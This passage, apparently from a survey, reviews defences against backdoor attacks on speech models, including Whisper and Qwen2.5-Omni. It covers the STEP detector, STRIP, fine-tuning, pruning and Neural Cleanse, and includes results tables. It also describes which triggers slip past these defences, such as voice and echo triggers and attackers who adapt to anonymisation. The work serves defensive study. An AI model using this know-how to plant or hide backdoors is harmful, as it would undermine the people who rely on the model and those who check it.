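Voice activity detection is a simpler way to remove a sound. A small model marks the parts of a recording that contain speech, and the system discards the rest. In *Hidden in Plain Sound*, Bartolini and colleagues link environmental sounds to phrases in Whisper's output. They test this defence and find that it can filter out non-speech triggers, with varying success.

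The method cannot remove a trigger carried by the speech. If a speaker's voice, an angry tone or a room's echo activates the backdoor, every stretch that contains words also contains the trigger, so discarding the trigger also discards the words. The same happens in any stretch where a dog's bark overlaps with a word. A spectrogram mask can separate overlapping sounds, but it can't undo a change of pitch or phase, because the recording contains no unaltered speech to recover.

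#### STEP

*STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a check for triggers that fail when the audio is disturbed, because a trigger can be unusually fragile as well as unusually strong. For example, a room-echo trigger stops working when the echo changes, while the speaker's words remain recognisable.

To detect triggered inputs, STEP mixes each input with other people's speech at three volumes, five times each, and records how often the predicted label changes. It also applies 11 distortions that leave the words and voice intact, including noise, echo, resampling and small speed changes, and records which of them change the label. A triggered input's label should change too rarely under mixing or too often under distortion.

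A separate detector learns what is normal for each test from clean recordings alone. STEP then combines the two anomaly scores, giving more weight to the one that varies less on clean speech:

$$s = (1-\beta)\, s_{distort} + \beta\, s_{mix}, \qquad \beta = \frac{1/\sigma^2_{mix}}{1/\sigma^2_{distort} + 1/\sigma^2_{mix}}$$

To run STEP, a defender needs some clean recordings, 26 extra queries per input and the model's predicted labels. STEP doesn't need the probabilities that STRIP uses, so a customer of an online service could run it.

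The victim model in the main experiment was an x-vector network that identifies 251 LibriSpeech speakers, with 20% of the data poisoned. The table gives the percentage chance that a detector ranks a random triggered clip as more suspicious than a random clean one, which is 50 for guessing. TeCo is an image defence that also applies distortions. The last column instead gives STEP's equal error rate, which is the share of triggered clips it misses when its threshold is set so that it wrongly flags the same share of clean clips.

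| Attack | STRIP | TeCo | STEP | STEP's equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tone | 99.97 | 8.82 | 99.97 | 0.51% |
| Environmental sound | 100.00 | 10.34 | 99.85 | 0.31% |
| Ultrasonic tone | 99.97 | 85.36 | 100.00 | 0.06% |
| PBSM | 91.61 | 16.40 | 97.34 | 8.47% |
| JingleBack | 88.42 | 21.04 | 94.96 | 8.13% |
| EmoBack | 76.56 | 13.02 | 97.65 | 6.78% |
| TrojanRoom | 76.23 | 4.77 | 95.67 | 7.53% |

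STRIP works as well as STEP against triggers that are added sounds, but much less well against emotion and room echo triggers. STEP's mixing test, used alone, does even worse against those two, scoring 57% and 58%, perhaps because it uses only labels. STEP's distortion test alone scores 94% on both, so it accounts for most of STEP's advantage there.

TeCo's scores are so far below 50 that reversing its classifications would make it a good detector of most of these attacks. Wang and colleagues explain this by saying that the distortions disturb ordinary speech more than they disturb the triggers. But they also say that TeCo flags inputs that stay unusually stable under distortion, so if their explanation were right, TeCo should have succeeded. More likely, the distortions break the triggers, which is the effect STEP's own distortion test relies on.

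Two other image defences, SCALE-UP and NEO, scored about 50 throughout. SCALE-UP changes the input's volume, but the speech models first adjust every recording to a standard level, which cancels the change. Against a speaker-verification model without this adjustment, SCALE-UP scored above 98. NEO hides a tenth of a second of the recording at a time, which does little against a trigger that lasts for all of it.

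STEP also worked on command recognition, although its equal error rate rose to 10.6% for a convolutional network and 11.7% for a recurrent one. In physical tests, it flagged every triggered recording that had fooled the model. These tests used only ten recordings per attack, task and phone, and Wang and colleagues do not report how many clean recordings STEP flagged under the same conditions.

Because attacks are rare in practice, most of STEP's alarms would be false even at its average equal error rate of 4.54%. If 100 of 100,000 inputs carried a trigger, STEP would catch about 95 of them but also flag about 4,500 clean inputs, so only about one alarm in fifty would be real. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more attacks.

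Wang and colleagues discuss an attacker who knows about STEP, but do not test STEP against one. They argue that a trigger must be present throughout the recording to survive distortion, and that such a trigger also dominates when mixed with other speech. A particular person's voice may be an exception, because it stays recognisable under moderate noise and echo but is obscured when another speaker is mixed in. A voice trigger could therefore behave much like ordinary speech in both tests. Of the attacks they tried, EmoBack is the closest to a voice trigger. They also did not run STEP on transcription, which would require measuring how much a whole sentence changes instead of checking one label.

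### Repairing the model

A defender who has access to the model's weights can try to remove the backdoor itself. The simplest method, clean fine-tuning, continues training on recordings the defender trusts. Nothing in those recordings reinforces the link between trigger and target, so the link may fade as the weights change. But the gradient for a weight is proportional to the output of the neuron that feeds it. If a neuron responds to the trigger but outputs zero on all clean speech, fine-tuning does not change its outgoing weights.

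Pruning removes the neurons that are inactive on ordinary speech. As Mohammadi and colleagues point out, an attacker who expects this can train the backdoor into neurons that ordinary speech also uses. To counter this, fine-pruning removes the inactive neurons and then fine-tunes the rest.

Yu and colleagues tested both repairs on four audio attacks. Each table cell gives the attack success rate, with clean accuracy in brackets.

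| Attack | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended sound | 95.6% (89.6%) | 0.3% (91.0%) | 1.3% (71.9%) |
| Opportunistic attack | 91.9% (88.6%) | 31.4% (90.7%) | 0.7% (50.6%) |
| Guitar effects | 93.6% (89.7%) | 1.6% (90.6%) | 5.2% (66.2%) |
| Ultrasonic pulse | 92.0% (87.7%) | 0.3% (89.3%) | 58.4% (39.4%) |

Fine-tuning slightly improved clean accuracy, while fine-pruning lowered it by 18 to 48 points. The network had only four convolutional layers, so it may have had few neurons that could be removed without hurting accuracy. Another pruning method, which removes channels that react too strongly to small changes, left all four backdoors intact.

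A model repaired by fine-tuning can misrecognise triggered speech even when the attack rarely succeeds. The repaired model correctly recognised 84.6% of commands with the blended sound, but only 16.9% of those with guitar effects and 7.7% of those with the opportunistic trigger. Some of these errors probably come from the triggers themselves, since strong guitar effects also cause errors in clean models.

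Fine-tuning was the most consistent repair across the benchmark. In the corresponding image tests, it reduced the attack success rate to 3–9%. In the text tests, the rate was still 18–50% after fine-tuning, and clean accuracy fell by 6 to 8 points. But the text task had only two classes, so an attack would appear to succeed about 20% of the time even on a clean model with 80% accuracy. Fine-tuning may therefore have removed most of the text backdoors, apart from the one attack whose success rate stayed near 50%.

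STRIP performed very differently in Yu and colleagues' audio tests than in the studies of SpeechGuard and STEP. It flagged 38% to 62% of triggered clips, but the reported figures imply that it also flagged nearly the same share of clean ones. When a quarter of the training labels were wrong, however, it caught 86% of clips with the ultrasonic pulse and raised few false alarms. Such swings suggest a problem with the threshold or the mixing volume, which SpeechGuard sets for each clip, more than a flaw in STRIP's underlying idea.

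How well fine-tuning works also depends on the attack. It barely weakened GDBack, and according to Mohammadi and colleagues, neither fine-tuning nor pruning was effective against PBSM. Fine-tuning almost removed the speaker-activated backdoor from Whisper, but it did not always do so for Qwen2.5-Omni.

Gradient-norm fine-tuning adds a penalty to the ordinary loss $L$ on clean recordings:

$$L'(\theta) = L(\theta) + \lambda \lVert \nabla_\theta L(\theta) \rVert$$

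This defence assumes that neurons involved in a backdoor tend to have larger gradients than others, so penalising the size of the gradient should change those neurons most. A large penalty weight $\lambda$ can also suppress what the model needs for ordinary speech, so the defender has to balance the penalty against the training loss. *BackdoorMBTI* does not include this method, so its loss of clean accuracy is hard to compare with that of other defences.

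#### Searching for the trigger

Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model. For each possible target $y_t$, it searches for a pattern $\delta$ and a mask $m$ that turn any clean input into that target while changing as little as possible:

$$\min_{m,\,\delta} \; \sum_{x} L\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m \odot \delta),\, y_t\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies the values cell by cell, and $\lVert m \rVert_1$ is the total size of the mask. In a clean model, turning "yes" and "stop" into "off" should take a large change, but a small mask is enough if a backdoor links a small trigger to "off".

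The method then checks whether any target needs an unusually small mask. Suppose the median mask size is 100 and the median difference from it is 15. The method multiplies 15 by about 1.48 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, which gives 22.2. A target with a mask of 40 then scores $60/22.2 \approx 2.7$, above the usual threshold of 2. A target with a mask of 62 scores 1.71 and passes. GDBack's real target also scored 1.71, so it passed too.

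A small delay across a band of frequencies is hard to imitate with a compact patch, and the same should apply to a change of pitch or a room's echo. Other attacks have no single target that stands out. MASTERKEY's trigger matches all speakers, and FAB, the attack on public speech models, has no target label. Transcription has no finite list of targets to search, and a model that identifies 5,994 speakers would need 5,994 searches.

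Yu and colleagues could not run Neural Cleanse on audio without modifying it, because their version requires fixed-size inputs. On images, repairing a model with the trigger that Neural Cleanse found cut the success rate of a simple patch attack from 94.9% to 0.1%, but clean accuracy fell from 77.1% to 48.9%.

### Attacks and defences side by side

Few of these defences have been tested against attackers who prepared for them. Pruning and voice anonymisation are exceptions. Anonymisation stopped the speaker-activated backdoor until the attacker added anonymised recordings to the poisoned data. The good results in the table therefore come mostly from tests in which the attacker did not account for the defence. "Untested" means that none of the experiments compared here covers that pair of attack and defence.

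| Attack | Filtering the data | Checking or altering the input | Clean fine-tuning | Pruning | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Malicious example design* | | | | | |
| Added sound | Clustering caught tones in speaker data but failed on commands | STRIP, SpeechGuard and STEP worked in their own studies; STRIP failed in *BackdoorMBTI* | Worked on two of three attacks | Cut success for two of three, at a high cost | Untested |
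| Changed pitch, effects, echo or phase | Worked on PBSM | STEP worked on three attacks; a low-pass filter failed on GDBack | Worked on guitar effects; failed on PBSM and GDBack | Failed on PBSM and GDBack; costly on guitar effects | Failed on GDBack |
| Emotional tone | Untested | STEP worked | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| MASTERKEY's average voice | Distance filter worked; clustering failed | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
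| Triggers in sound and picture | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| *Victim model fine-tuning* | | | | | |
| One person's voice, in a published model | No data to filter | Anonymisation worked until the attacker adapted | Worked on Whisper; partly on Qwen2.5-Omni | Untested | Untested |
| FAB, in a public speech model | No data to filter | Untested | Failed at the usual length; worked with far more speech and training | Untested | No target label to search for |
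| TrojanModel's added network | No data to filter | Low-pass filtering and resampling worked, according to Wang and colleagues | Untested | Untested | Untested |
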